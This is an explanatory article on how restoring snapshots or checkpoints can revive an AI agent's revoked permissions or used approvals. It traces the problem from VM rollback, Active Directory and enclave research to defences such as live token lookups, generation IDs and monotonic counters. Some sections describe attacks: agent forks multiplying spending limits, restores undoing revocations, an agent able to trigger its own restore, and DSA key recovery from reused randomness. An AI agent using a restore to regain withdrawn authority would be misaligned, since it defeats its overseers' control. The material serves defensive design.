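# How restoring a snapshot or checkpoint can bring back an AI agent's revoked permissions

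## How a restore can undo a revocation

An AI agent can regain a revoked permission without anyone granting it again. This happens when an administrator withdraws the permission and someone later restores the agent, or a service that decides what the agent may do, from a copy saved before the withdrawal. The copy either still holds the old permission or lacks the record of its withdrawal, and the system continues from there. Engineers encountered this problem in virtual machines and protected hardware before AI agents existed. It now affects agents because the frameworks for building them increasingly offer saving and rewinding to recover from errors. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this trend as a security gap.

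### Permissions and credentials

An agent here is a program in which a large language model chooses one action after another to reach a user's goal. To act, the model writes a tool call with the name of a tool and the details of the request, such as a refund of $80 on a certain order. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "permission" to mean a specific operation that policy allows, and "approval" to mean explicit confirmation from a user or designated reviewer that lets a sensitive operation go ahead. A single-use approval covers one action and should lapse once the agent has taken it.

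The permission authority is the service that grants, revokes and records permissions. The resource is the service or data that the agent acts on, and it accepts or refuses each request. The agent sends a credential with each request. The credential is typically a token, a string of characters that the authority issued to the agent earlier. Revocation means withdrawing a permission or credential before it expires.

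How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on the design of the token. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) describe two designs in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, a standard for the protocol that many applications use to obtain limited access to one another. A self-contained token carries everything the resource needs for its decision, so the resource checks the authority's signature and the expiry date without contacting the authority. Such a token stays usable until it expires, unless the authority and the resource have set up another channel for news of revocations. A reference token points to a record at the authority, which the resource has to look up each time an agent presents the token, so changing the record disables the token at its next use. Zhou and Zhang argue more generally that an agent's valid credential does not establish that an action is still authorised, because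 an administrator may have revoked the grant behind it or another agent may have used up the amount that grant allowed.

### What a restore brings back

A snapshot is a saved copy of a whole machine or of a sandbox, the isolated machine in which an agent runs. It contains the disk and often the memory and running programs. A checkpoint saves only the agent's work at a given point, such as its conversation, its progress through a task or its project files. Restoring a snapshot or checkpoint means putting it back into use.

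*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore agents, and sorts them by recovery boundary, the line between the state a restore brings back and the state it leaves alone. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves messages, intermediate results and pending steps, but not the files the agent works on. The coding assistant Cline saves project files along with the matching position in the task history, and users can restore either one separately. E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes, saves the file system and the memory, including running processes. None of the 12 systems rewinds anything in the outside world, such as remote databases, mailboxes or payment services.

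Here s(t) is the state inside the recovery boundary at time t, and W(t) is the state of the outside world. If someone saves s(t2) and restores it at t4, the agent resumes in the combination (s(t2), W(t4)). This simplifies the model of Wu and colleagues by leaving out any internal parts that the saved copy does not cover. In the original run, s(t2) occurred only with W(t2). If the administrator revoked a permission between t2 and t4, the restored state predates a revocation that has already happened in the outside world.

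### One refund, four arrangements

Take a customer-support agent that may issue refunds.

- t1, 09:00: The permission authority grants the permission, and the agent receives a token valid until 17:00.
- t2, 10:00: The hosting platform saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, token included.
- t3, 11:00: An administrator revokes the permission, and the platform deletes the token from the sandbox.
- t4, 12:00: Someone restores the 10:00 snapshot.
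- t5, 12:05: The agent requests a refund.

Whether the refund service pays depends on where the record of the 11:00 revocation is, and on whether anything consults that record.

| Arrangement | What decides the request at 12:05 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-only check | The token's signature and expiry date | May pay |
| Live lookup | The authority's current record | Refuses |
| Local list | A revocation list inside the restored sandbox | May pay |
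| Restored authority | The authority's record as of a 10:30 backup | May pay |

With a signature-only check, the refund service finds that the signature is genuine and that the token has almost five hours left, so it pays. The revocation stopped the agent at 11:00 only because the platform deleted the agent's copy of the token, and the restore has put that copy back. If the agent had kept another copy elsewhere, it could have continued issuing refunds without a restore. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived tokens to limit how long a revoked token still works. If tokens lasted 30 minutes, the one in the snapshot would have expired by 10:30 at the latest. The restore doesn't change the refund service's clock, so the service would reject the token, and the agent would have to request a new one from the authority, whose record shows the revocation. A restore before the token expired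 would still let the agent issue refunds.

Under the live lookup, the refund service sends the token to the authority, which replies whether it is still active. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this kind of query. The authority runs on another machine, so restoring the sandbox does not change its record, which has included the revocation since 11:00. The refund service therefore refuses, even though the agent's token is intact and correctly signed. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of check on agents that had changed their plans after a tool failure, rather than returned from a snapshot. Fresh authorisation checks at the moment of execution stopped all 112 scripted operations that relied on outdated authority. A less demanding variant compares the token with a revocation epoch, a number that the authority raises at each revocation.

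The live lookup works only if the refund service gets a current answer. If the service reuses an answer from 10:55, it will pay. Lodderstedt and colleagues also allow for a propagation delay, during which some of the authority's servers have received a revocation and others have not. If the authority doesn't answer, the refund service must either refuse, which also blocks legitimate refunds, or pay without knowing whether the permission has been revoked.

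A local list works like the live lookup, except that it is stored inside the sandbox. Suppose a gateway program in the sandbox checks each tool call against a file of revoked permissions, and the refund service accepts whatever the gateway forwards. At 11:00 the administrator revokes the agent's refund permission by adding a line to the file. At 12:00 the restore returns the file to its 10:00 contents. The gateway's check still runs without error, but the line is gone, so the gateway forwards the agent's refund request. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) reports that Goose, a production agent, stores its users' approvals in a local file called permission.yaml. If a snapshot includes such a file, restoring it will bring back any approval the user removed after the snapshot was taken.

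In the case of the restored authority, the refund service correctly makes the live query, but an operator has also restored the authority's database from a 10:30 backup, perhaps while repairing the same outage. That backup predates the revocation, so the authority reports the permission as active, and the refund service cannot tell this answer from a correct one. A backup from 11:15 would have preserved the revocation. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report from HashiCorp Vault, software that stores and issues secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of the database.

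A restore can also bring back a single-use permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves one refund at 09:30, the platform saves the snapshot at 10:00, and the agent uses the approval at 10:40. After the 12:00 restore, the agent's conversation shows the approval but not the payment, so the refund still appears to be due. A signature-only check would let a second refund through, as would a list of used approvals kept inside the sandbox or an authority restored to 10:30. A live lookup would stop it if the authority recorded the use at 10:40, but an authority that records only revocations would still report the approval as valid. In a small experiment by Zheng and colleagues, both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded against a signature-only check, while a server-side record stopped every such attempt.

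The authority also has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Zhou and Zhang make this point about shared purchase limits, where two agents will both buy if both can read "one remaining" before either records its purchase.

### Outdated state and forged state

In the refund example, the token bears the authority's real signature, and the snapshot exactly matches what the platform saved. A signature proves who issued a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading it. Neither proves freshness, meaning that the data is the latest version, because yesterday's state decrypts and verifies just as well as today's. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) points out that preserving a protected software module's confidentiality and integrity is not enough if someone can return it to a "correct but stale version" of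 its state.

Researchers have analyzed this problem most fully for trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that shield a program from the operator of the computer it runs on. The shielded program, called an enclave, has to store its data on a disk that the operator controls, so it encrypts and authenticates the data. The operator cannot read or alter the file, but can give the enclave an older version. Making a system run on genuine but outdated state is called a rollback attack.

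*The Forking Way* (2024) gives an example. An enclave starts in state s0 and computes each new state from the previous one and an input, so that s1 = f(s0, i1) and s2 = f(s1, i2). It saves every state to disk. After the enclave saves s1, the adversary stops it and restarts it from s0 instead. When the input i2 arrives, the enclave computes f(s0, i2), which doesn't depend on i1. If i1 is the revocation and i2 is the refund request, the enclave approves the refund.

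The adversary can get the same result without rolling anything back, by starting two copies from s0 and delivering the revocation to one and the refund request to the other. Two or more copies running from the same saved state form a fork. Defences against rollback do not necessarily prevent forks. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) analysed 72 proposals built on SGX, Intel's version of such hardware, and found roughly 20% of them vulnerable to an attacker who runs several copies. Some of the vulnerable proposals do withstand rollback, because they use monotonic counters, numbers that software can raise but never lower.

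Agents are easy to fork, since a single E2B snapshot can start any number of sandboxes. Deleting the token from one sandbox leaves it in the others. Forking also multiplies limits. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each inherits the full grant, they can spend 200 between them, although each stays within its limit. The same happens with two sandboxes started from one snapshot, unless the resource or the authority keeps a shared count.

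In a replay attack, someone resends a genuine earlier message or credential to a receiver whose own state is current. The receiver can protect itself by recording what it has already accepted. Restores often combine replay with rollback. The agent presents an old approval again, and the authority accepts it because an operator has rolled back the record that would have revealed the replay.

### Who starts the restore

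Many restores are legitimate repairs. Strackx and Piessens note in *Ariadne* (2016) that machines crash, reboot and lose power unexpectedly, so protected software needs a safe way to recover its state. The operator who restores the refund agent at 12:00 may be fixing a damaged disk and not know about the revocation an hour earlier. In that case, a monitor that looks for intruders would find none. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) accepts that operators sometimes need older state and describes a system, Rebound, that checks each declared rollback against a policy and records it in a tamper-evident log. An auditor could see from the log that the restore took place, but the policy would still have to specify what happens to permissions revoked after the snapshot was taken.

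An outsider can trigger a restore without access to the restore function by making the agent fail. Zheng and colleagues consider a malicious tool service that crashes the agent just after an irreversible action, so that the framework automatically restores it. Wu and colleagues add that an error message or a malformed response may be enough. But the outsider rarely chooses which copy is restored. If recovery resumes from the latest checkpoint, the attack can undo only what has happened since. That may include a payment made seconds ago, but is less likely to include a revocation from last week.

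Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who deliberately restores an agent to an earlier checkpoint, then directs it to a new target using the credentials it held at that checkpoint. The employee needs no skill beyond ordinary use of the product.

The agent may also be able to start the restore, for instance if its sandbox contains the key to the hosting provider's snapshot service. Wu and colleagues consider a hostile component that can reach the rollback interface and uses it within the permissions the interface grants. Zhu and Wang assume that the adversary controls the agent's model and planning, keeps old credentials and can restore any earlier version of the agent. Both are assumptions about what a defence should withstand, not reports of agents that have done this. Even an agent with this much control over its sandbox cannot roll back a permission authority on another machine unless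 it can also reach that machine's backups.

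## Virtual machine snapshots and the first diagnosis, from 2005

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. A program called a hypervisor runs it on a physical host, and an operator can copy, save and restore the machine much like a file. In 2005, as companies were rapidly adopting virtual machines, Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *When Virtual is Harder than Real* described what goes wrong when security software assumes that a computer only moves forward in time. Restoring a machine, they wrote, can "re-enable previously disabled accounts or passwords, use previously retired encryption keys". It can also undo firewall changes, remove security patches and bring back malware that an administrator had deleted.

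On a physical machine, every later state includes the changes that administrators have made. Garfinkel and Rosenblum compare the history of a virtual machine to a tree, because an operator can return to any saved point and continue from there, or start several machines from it. Earlier snapshots also contain any secret that the machine has since deleted, such as the refund agent's token.

Restoring a machine also makes used credentials valid again. S/KEY, a login system with one-time passwords, sent each password over the network unencrypted and relied on attackers never having seen the session before. An eavesdropper could record the passwords, but the machine would accept each one only once. If someone restored the machine to a point before those logins, the recorded passwords worked again.

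Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed moving security state out of the guest, the operating system inside the virtual machine. Logins could go through an external service, or the guest could keep its accounts and firewall rules in separate storage that a restore doesn't change. An external login service works like the live lookup in the refund example. They also wanted a way to notify guest software after a restart so it could replace any keys it held.

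### Repeated randomness

These arguments were based on how the systems worked. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) noted that nobody had yet reported such a weakness in a real system, and they set out to find one. They looked at random numbers, which cryptographic software must neither reveal nor reuse. Programs often generate random data in advance and hold it in memory. A snapshot that includes memory saves this data, so every run from that snapshot starts with the same random data.

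Their first target was the web browser. Security experts recommended browsing inside a virtual machine and resetting it after an infection, so resets were part of normal use. To open an encrypted connection, the browser chose a random secret, encrypted it and sent it to the server, and both sides derived their session keys from it. Ristenpart and Yilek saved a machine with the browser open, restored it and visited one server, then restored it again and visited another. Firefox sent both servers the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux. An operator of the first server who intercepted the second connection could therefore have decrypted it. Chrome behaved the same way on Linux if it had visited an encrypted site before the snapshot. But about 100 mouse movements after the restore gave Firefox enough new randomness to choose a different secret, and the other browsers they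 tested on Windows never sent the same secret to both servers.

The attack on servers exposed a long-lived key. Ristenpart and Yilek configured the Apache web server to sign its connections with DSA, a signature scheme that needs a new random number k for each signature. The server's private key is x, h is a hash of the signed message, r is a value computed from k, and q is a public prime. The second half of the signature is

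s = (h + x·r) / k (mod q).

If the server signs two different messages with the same k, then r is also the same, and an observer can subtract one equation from the other:

k = (h1 − h2) / (s1 − s2) (mod q), and then x = (s1·k − h1) / r (mod q).

An attacker therefore needs only two signatures to recover the private key and impersonate the server. If a permission authority signed its tokens this way, the attacker could issue new tokens with any permission, which is worse than regaining an old one.

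Apache did add new data before each connection, but by default this was only the time, a process number and part of the program's memory. The attack worked if two connections, each after a separate restore, arrived at the same second on the server's clock. Ristenpart and Yilek ran five restores in each configuration, giving ten pairs to compare. With the VirtualBox hypervisor, all ten pairs reused the signing randomness. With VMware, between zero and six pairs did, depending on the clock settings and on whether they rebooted the host between trials.

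VirtualBox reached ten out of ten with clock synchronisation on. Restored machines often began answering requests before they had corrected their clocks. Revocation could have a similar gap, because a restored machine that downloads the current revocation list at startup may already be accepting requests when the list arrives.

Taking fresh randomness from the operating system is not a reliable fix, because a restore resets the operating system's generator too. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) documented cases in which Linux's generator produced the same output each time a machine resumed from the same snapshot. Ristenpart and Yilek proposed limiting the damage with a technique they called hedging. The software mixes the random number with the message and the key before using it, so that two different messages get different values of k even if the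 underlying randomness repeats. Hedging protects the signing key but does not stop a restore from bringing back a server's old accounts and permissions.

### Limits that count attempts

In 2012, *Defending against VM Rollback Attack*, by Xia, Liu and colleagues, described two ways an attacker who controls the hypervisor could benefit from restoring an old snapshot without the user's knowledge. The attacker could undo a permission change, so that someone the user has blocked can see the user's later information. The attacker could also keep guessing a password. The guest may lock the account after three failures or erase its data after ten, but restoring the machine before the limit is reached returns the failure counter to its earlier value.

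A limit on attempts works only if the count lasts as long as the attacker keeps trying. A restore resets the count but not what the attacker has learned from each wrong guess. If there are N possible codes, the attacker can try k of them per restore, and each cycle takes c seconds, then trying every code takes at most

T = ⌈N/k⌉ × c.

*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) demonstrated this on a phone. The iPhone 5c combined the user's passcode with a key built into its processor, so an attacker had to try codes on the phone itself. Repeated failures led to longer and longer waits, and users could set the phone to erase everything after ten failures. With that setting on, an attacker would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing one of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes. But the phone kept the failure count in a separate memory chip. Skorobogatov copied the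 chip's contents, tried six codes, restored the old contents and started again. Preparing several copies in advance halved the time per cycle.

| Passcode | Method | Restores needed | Time per cycle | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | Rewriting one chip | 1,667 | 90 seconds | About 42 hours |
| 4 digits | Copies prepared in advance | 1,667 | 45 seconds | About 21 hours |
| 6 digits | Copies prepared in advance | 166,667 | 45 seconds | About 87 days |

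The parts cost under $100. Earlier that year, the FBI director had said of this method, "It doesn't work". Rewriting a single chip 1,667 times was feasible but risky, since such chips tolerate only a few thousand rewrites. Finding a six-digit code would probably have taken enough rewrites to destroy the chip.

The same reasoning applies to any count inside the recovery boundary. Suppose a program in an agent's sandbox limits the agent to five refunds a day, and the refund service relies on that program to enforce the limit. If the platform saves a snapshot while the count is zero and restores it three times during the day, the agent can issue 20 refunds. A count kept by the refund service would stop the agent at five. A monotonic counter in hardware would too, provided the program checked its saved count against that counter.

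Xia and colleagues allowed restores but logged them, as Rebound later did. They added the log to CloudVisor, a small protective layer beneath the hypervisor. Each entry records the operation, the time and a hash that identifies the exact snapshot. A security chip protects the log from tampering, and the time comes from an outside service because the host's clock could be wrong. The customer can audit the log or set rules in advance, such as forbidding restores to any version from before a certain date because of security changes made since.

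Such a log is much better at exposing password guessing than at exposing an undone revocation. Password guessing shows up as hundreds of restores from one snapshot, but undoing a revocation takes only one restore, which may look like ordinary maintenance. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could fake a crash to explain a restore, and that a sophisticated attacker who knows the customer's rules may get past them. A customer who only reads the log afterwards will also find out too late to stop what was done with the restored permission. A rule against restoring any snapshot taken before the latest revocation would prevent the restore, but someone has to update the rule at every revocation.

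### Accounts that return in Active Directory

Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's user accounts, passwords and groups. Several servers called domain controllers each keep a copy of the directory and check logins against it. An administrator can make a change on any ordinary controller, and the controllers pass changes to one another. A restore can interrupt this exchange, so that one controller still accepts an account that the others refuse.

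Each controller numbers the changes made on it with an update sequence number, or USN. Its database also has an identifier called the invocation ID. The other controllers remember the highest number they have received under each invocation ID and request only later changes. Microsoft's *A Windows Server domain controller logs Directory Services event 2095* explains the failure with three controllers, DC1, DC2 and DC3:

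1. An administrator creates ten accounts on DC1, as changes 1 to 10. They reach DC2 and DC3.
2. The administrator saves a disk image of DC1.
3. DC1 makes changes 11 to 50, including password resets and new accounts. These also reach the other two controllers.
4. DC1 fails, and the administrator copies the old image back. DC1 now has only changes 1 to 10, under the same invocation ID as before.

DC2 still has a record that DC1 reached change 50. It doesn't send changes 11 to 50 back, because according to that record DC1 already has them. When DC1 numbers its new changes from 11 again, the other controllers ignore them until the numbers pass 50. Microsoft calls this a USN rollback. The monitoring tools report no replication errors, because each controller appears to be up to date.

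The failure can affect any object or attribute in the directory, including a disabled account, though Microsoft's example does not include one. If the administrator disabled an account on DC1 as change 30, the restored DC1 has it enabled while DC2 and DC3 have it disabled. Whether the user can log in then depends on which controller handles the login. Password resets can be undone on DC1 in the same way. Microsoft describes users who cannot log in because DC1 has their old passwords, so someone who stole an old password could also still use it on DC1.

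A revocation made on another controller is more likely to survive. If the administrator disabled the account on DC2, the restored DC1 should receive that change again, because the old image also contains DC1's earlier record of which of DC2's changes it had received. Deletions can be an exception, because Active Directory keeps a marker for each deleted object only for a set period, the tombstone lifetime. Microsoft's *Running Domain Controllers in Hyper-V* warns against resuming a controller from a saved state older than this. By then the other controllers may have discarded the marker, so DC1 would never receive the deletion.

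Newer controllers can detect some of these rollbacks. If DC1 sends DC2 a number that DC2 has already received under the same invocation ID, the system logs event 2095 and pauses DC1's Net Logon service to prevent further changes there. But if DC1 makes more than 40 new changes before it next contacts DC2, its number is already past 50 and the check misses the rollback.

Backup software designed for Active Directory avoids the problem by giving the restored database a new invocation ID. DC2 has no record of changes under the new ID, so the two controllers exchange what each is missing, and DC1 receives the disabled account's current status. The new ID marks the database as restored, which prevents the failure even when the backup is as old as the disk image.

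### VM-GenerationID

Restoring a snapshot from outside the machine skips that procedure. Windows Server 2012 added a safeguard called VM-GenerationID, a 128-bit number that the hypervisor supplies to the virtual machine and the domain controller copies into its own database. According to Rickard Nobel AB, the hypervisor has to change the number when someone restores a snapshot or clones the machine, but not after an ordinary restart or a move to another host. After a restore, the database therefore contains the old number while the hypervisor supplies a new one.

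Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Architecture* goes through an example, with G1 and G2 here standing for the two values of the number.

| Time | Event | DC1's latest USN | Invocation ID | Number in database | Number from hypervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Administrator takes a snapshot | 100 | A | G1 | G1 |
| T2 | DC1 makes 100 changes and DC2 copies them | 200 | A | G1 | G1 |
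| T3 | Administrator restores the T1 snapshot | 100 | A | G1 | G2 |
| T4 | DC1 makes 150 new changes | 250 | B | G2 | G2 |

Before DC1 commits a change, it compares the two numbers. They match at T2 but differ at T4, so DC1 replaces its invocation ID with B before it writes anything. It also discards its pool of relative identifiers, a block of numbers it uses to give each new account a unique identity. Otherwise, DC1 could give a new account an identity that already belonged to another account, along with any permissions attached to it. DC1 then saves G2 and commits its changes under the new invocation ID. At the next scheduled replication, DC2 requests these changes and sends back the ones DC1 lost. A controller makes the same comparison each time it boots.

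If the changes at T2 included a revocation, DC1 lacks it until that replication and may accept the revoked account in the meantime. DC1 can recover the revocation only if another controller received it before the restore. If the administrator disabled an account on DC1 and restored the snapshot before DC2 had copied the change, no controller would have a record of it. In a domain with only one controller, the restore would always lose the revocation.

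The protection also covers only software that uses it. Other programs in the machine can read the number, but their developers have to decide what to discard when it changes. Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)* advises administrators to ask the vendors of any other software on the machine how to check its state after an accidental restore, and still recommends against using snapshots as backups. If the hypervisor does not supply the number, the controller has only the older USN check.

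Anyone who controls the hypervisor can defeat the comparison by restoring the T1 snapshot and supplying G1 again, which makes the two numbers match. Microsoft doesn't claim to protect against this, and in its Hyper-V guide it says to treat the host's administrator as equivalent to an administrator of the whole domain. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) note that trusted execution environments for whole virtual machines do not stop disk rollback either.

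### Many sandboxes from one snapshot

Domain controllers rarely need restoring, but cloud services that run short programs restore snapshots all the time because it is faster than starting from nothing. These services use microVMs, small virtual machines designed to start quickly. Brooker, Graf and colleagues (2021) report in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* that downloading and initialising a customer's code on AWS Lambda could take up to 60 seconds. Firecracker, the hypervisor that Lambda uses, could restore an initialised machine in as little as 4 milliseconds. A provider can therefore prepare one machine, save it and start many copies, as E2B's customers can with agent sandboxes.

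The copies are identical by design, so each begins with the same passwords, tokens and random seeds. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on sharing microVM snapshots efficiently, requires the shared image to stay unchanged so that every restore starts from the same state. Brooker and colleagues point out that this can break more than encryption. Many services have clients attach a random identifier to each request so that a repeated request has no further effect. If two copies generate the same identifier for two different refunds, the refund service may treat the second as a repeat and not pay it.

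Brooker and colleagues proposed two additions to Linux. The first, MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND, lets a program mark parts of its memory for the system to erase when it suspends the machine, before the snapshot. If a random number generator finds its seed erased after a restore, it collects a new one, which took about 11 microseconds in their tests. A program can protect secrets in the same way and fetch them again from a key management service. This would also defend against restored permissions if an agent's token wasn't also on disk, because the restored agent would have to request a new token, as it would if the old one had expired.

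The second addition, SysGenId, extends the idea of VM-GenerationID to ordinary programs. Linux provides a number that increases after a restore, and each program watching it confirms when it has responded to the change. The hosting platform can hold back all requests until every watching program has confirmed. This would close the gap that Ristenpart and Yilek exploited, in which restored servers answered requests before correcting their clocks. But SysGenId doesn't remove secrets from the snapshot, so a program that ignores the number keeps using its old token.

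Neither proposal was designed for revocation, and restoring a single copy is enough to bring back a revoked permission. Brooker and colleagues argue that a microVM restored without any possibility of cloning is, for practical purposes, the same machine as before, which is reasonable if the aim is to avoid duplicates. To catch a revoked permission that has come back, a platform would have to change the number at every restore, and the agent's software would have to respond by checking its permissions again.

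Both mechanisms can fail because of timing. If a program generates a random number before the snapshot and uses it afterwards, every restored copy uses the same number, even if each copy's generator has a new seed. Brooker and colleagues conclude that something outside the machine has to hold back the machine's actions until it has finished updating. Permission checks have the same weakness. If a platform saves the sandbox after the agent has passed a check but before it sends the refund request, every restored copy resumes after the check, and only a further check by the refund service can stop the payment.

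## Proving that saved state is the latest, from 2011

VM-GenerationID depends on a trustworthy hypervisor. A program on an untrusted host must check for itself that the state it receives after a restart is the latest. Encryption and signatures do not prove this, so the program has to compare the saved state with a small piece of information that the host cannot return to an earlier value.

*Rollbaccine* (2025), a paper on disk storage for protected programs, separates two guarantees. Rollback detection ensures that the program never runs on outdated data, but an attack can still make it lose data and stop running. Rollback resistance also ensures that the program recovers to a state it could have reached without the attack. When a permission has been revoked, stopping is usually less harmful than running on outdated data, because a stopped refund service can't issue refunds.

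### Counters and crashes

Suppose the gateway that checks refund requests runs in an enclave and keeps its own list of revoked permissions. It encrypts the list and saves it on a disk that the host controls. The hardware provides a monotonic counter. Each time the list changes, the gateway raises the counter and saves the counter's new value with the list. After a restart, it accepts a saved list only if the saved value matches the counter, so it rejects any copy from before the latest revocation.

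However, raising the counter and saving the state are separate writes, and the machine can crash between them. For example, v and c might both be 7 when a revocation arrives.

If the gateway raises the counter to 8 and then crashes before saving its new state, the newest state on disk is number 7. The gateway rejects that state, and no state 8 exists. Parno and colleagues point out that the program can then never continue, even though nobody has attacked it. Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, add that the program cannot distinguish this crash from a rollback and may report an honest host as malicious.

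If the gateway saves first, an ordinary crash does little harm. The counter is still at 7, the gateway accepts state 7, and the administrator, who has received no confirmation, can send the revocation again. But a hostile host can use the gap to prepare a second state with the same number:

| Step | Event | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gateway loads state 7 and receives a harmless query | 7 |
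| 2 | It saves state 8a, and the host kills it before it raises the counter | 7 |
| 3 | The host restarts it from state 7 and delivers the revocation | 7 |
| 4 | It saves state 8b, raises the counter and confirms the revocation | 8 |
| 5 | The host restarts it from state 8a | 8 |

Both 8a and 8b carry the number 8, so the gateway accepts 8a at step 5. The revocation is lost, even though the administrator has a confirmation. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) traces this weakness to the counter, whose value does not identify one particular state. An attacker who times the restarts well can produce several states that match it.

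Raising the counter less often can reduce the problem. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes PALÆMON, which manages secrets for protected programs. At startup, PALÆMON exits unless the version number in its database equals the counter. It then raises the counter before accepting any request, so the database lags behind while the service runs. Before stopping, it makes the two equal again so that it can restart. A second copy started from the same database would exit because the counter is ahead. A service restarting after a crash would exit for the same reason. This rule prevents automatic recovery from crashes, but PALÆMON doesn't have to wait for the counter at every update.

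### Memoir

Memoir, which Parno and colleagues built in 2011, solves the crash problem by replacing the number with a summary of the program's history. The summary is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. It starts at H(0) = 0, and after request r(n) it becomes

H(n) = Hash(H(n−1) ‖ r(n)),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. Each saved state carries the summary that led to it. The current summary is in a small memory inside the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security chip found in many computers. This memory, called NVRAM, keeps its contents without power, and only the protected program can write to its part of it.

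Before it runs a request, the program writes the new summary to NVRAM. If the machine crashes before the new state reaches the disk, the host supplies the previous state and the last request. The program hashes the two together and compares the result with the summary in NVRAM. If they match, it runs the request again and recovers the lost state.

In the attack on the gateway, the harmless query at step 1 would set NVRAM to Hash(H(7) ‖ query). After killing the gateway, the host could restart it from state 7 only with the same query, because any other request would give a different hash. Once the gateway had processed the query and then the revocation, the summary in NVRAM would cover both, so state 8a would no longer match it.

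Running a request twice is safe only if the program is deterministic, so that the same state and request always produce the same result. Otherwise, an attacker could crash the program repeatedly until it gave the answer the attacker wanted. Parno and colleagues remove the usual sources of variation by treating the time as part of the request and drawing random numbers from a saved seed. An agent is not deterministic if its language model can answer the same prompt differently after a restore.

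Memoir also updates NVRAM before running a request, so that cutting the power can't erase the record of it. For example, a password checker might take longer when the password is wrong. If it updated NVRAM only after checking, an attacker could cut the power as soon as the delay became noticeable, and the checker would have no record of the guess. With Memoir's order, the attacker can only repeat the same guess.

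Parno and colleagues proved the safety of the design with 5,816 machine-checked steps. Memoir withstands someone who controls the operating system, the disk and the power switch, but not someone who reads the memory chips directly. It also does not stop the host from deleting the saved state or turning the machine off. In their comparison, Niu and colleagues say Memoir prevents rollback but not forks. In the original description, however, the program checks NVRAM before every request, so a second copy on the same machine should fail as soon as the first copy's state has advanced.

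### The limits of the hardware

Memoir's basic version writes to the TPM's NVRAM at every request, which TPMs were not built to handle. Parno and colleagues measured 34 to 82 milliseconds per write and expected a chip to tolerate about 100,000 writes, so one write per second would wear it out in under 28 hours. The chip's monotonic counters were no better, since the specification required them to support only one increment every five seconds.

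A second version, Memoir-Opt, keeps most of the summary in a TPM register. Software can only extend this register, which replaces its value with a hash of the old value and something new, or reset it to zero by rebooting. It therefore can't set the register to a value of its choice. Extending the register doesn't wear out NVRAM. Just before shutdown, Memoir-Opt folds the register's value into NVRAM.

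An attacker could cut the power before that happens, so that the register returns to zero while NVRAM still matches an old state. Memoir-Opt therefore sets a warning bit in NVRAM when it first extends the register, and clears the bit only after folding the register's value into NVRAM. If the program finds the bit set and the register at zero, it refuses to run. The attacker could also try to rebuild an earlier register value by repeating old requests, but the program mixes a secret into each extension. Memoir-Opt writes to NVRAM twice per boot, and Parno and colleagues estimated that the chip would last more than 136 years at that rate. Memoir-Opt also needs a backup power supply, because an accidental power failure would trigger the same refusal. Basic Memoir added about 76 milliseconds to a request, and Memoir-Opt cut that by 17 milliseconds.

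Intel also offered monotonic counters for SGX enclaves. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found in *ROTE* that one increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the model, and that the counter memory failed after about 1.05 million writes. A program that updated its state every 250 milliseconds would wear out the memory in about three days, or in two years if it updated every minute. Removing the battery that powers the computer's firmware settings, or reinstalling Intel's software, deleted all the counters. According to Niu and colleagues, the latest version of SGX no longer supported them by 2022.

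According to Niu and colleagues, Strackx and Piessens reduced the wear by counting in a Gray code, which changes only one bit at every step. In ordinary binary, going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) changes four bits. Some flash storage has a replay-protected memory block, a small area with its own secure counter. *CRISP* (2024), a system that adds rollback protection to unmodified programs in SGX enclaves, uses such a counter on a separate USB computer. *CRISP* reports that this counter lasts much longer and responds faster than the other off-the-shelf counters it considers.

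Even a fast counter is tied to one machine. Brandenburger and colleagues note that an enclave cannot simply stop on one server and restart on another with the same counter, so moving the enclave requires help from a trusted party. Cloud platforms routinely move programs between servers, which was one reason to look beyond a single machine for proof that saved state is the latest.

### ROTE: counters on other machines

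ROTE replaces the hardware counter with copies of a software counter in enclaves on several machines. When the refund gateway changes its state, it increments its counter and waits until enough of the other machines have recorded the new value. After a restart, it retrieves the values from the other machines and compares the highest with the number in its saved state.

The size of the group depends on how many machines can fail. Let f be the number whose SGX hardware an attacker has broken and u the number that may be unreachable at any moment. Matetic and colleagues require

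n = f + 2u + 1

machines. An update reaches at least n − u of them, which is f + u + 1. At the next restart, u of those may be unreachable and f may lie. That still leaves one machine to report the latest value truthfully.

With f = 1 and u = 1, the group needs four machines, A to D. Suppose a revocation raises the counter from 7 to 8 while A is cut off from the network, so only B, C and D record it. Later the host restarts the gateway from state 7. A has reconnected but still has 7, the attacker controls B and makes it answer 7 too, and D is unreachable. C answers 8, so the gateway rejects the old state. In a group of only A, B and C, the attacker could have waited until C was unreachable, and both remaining answers would have been 7.

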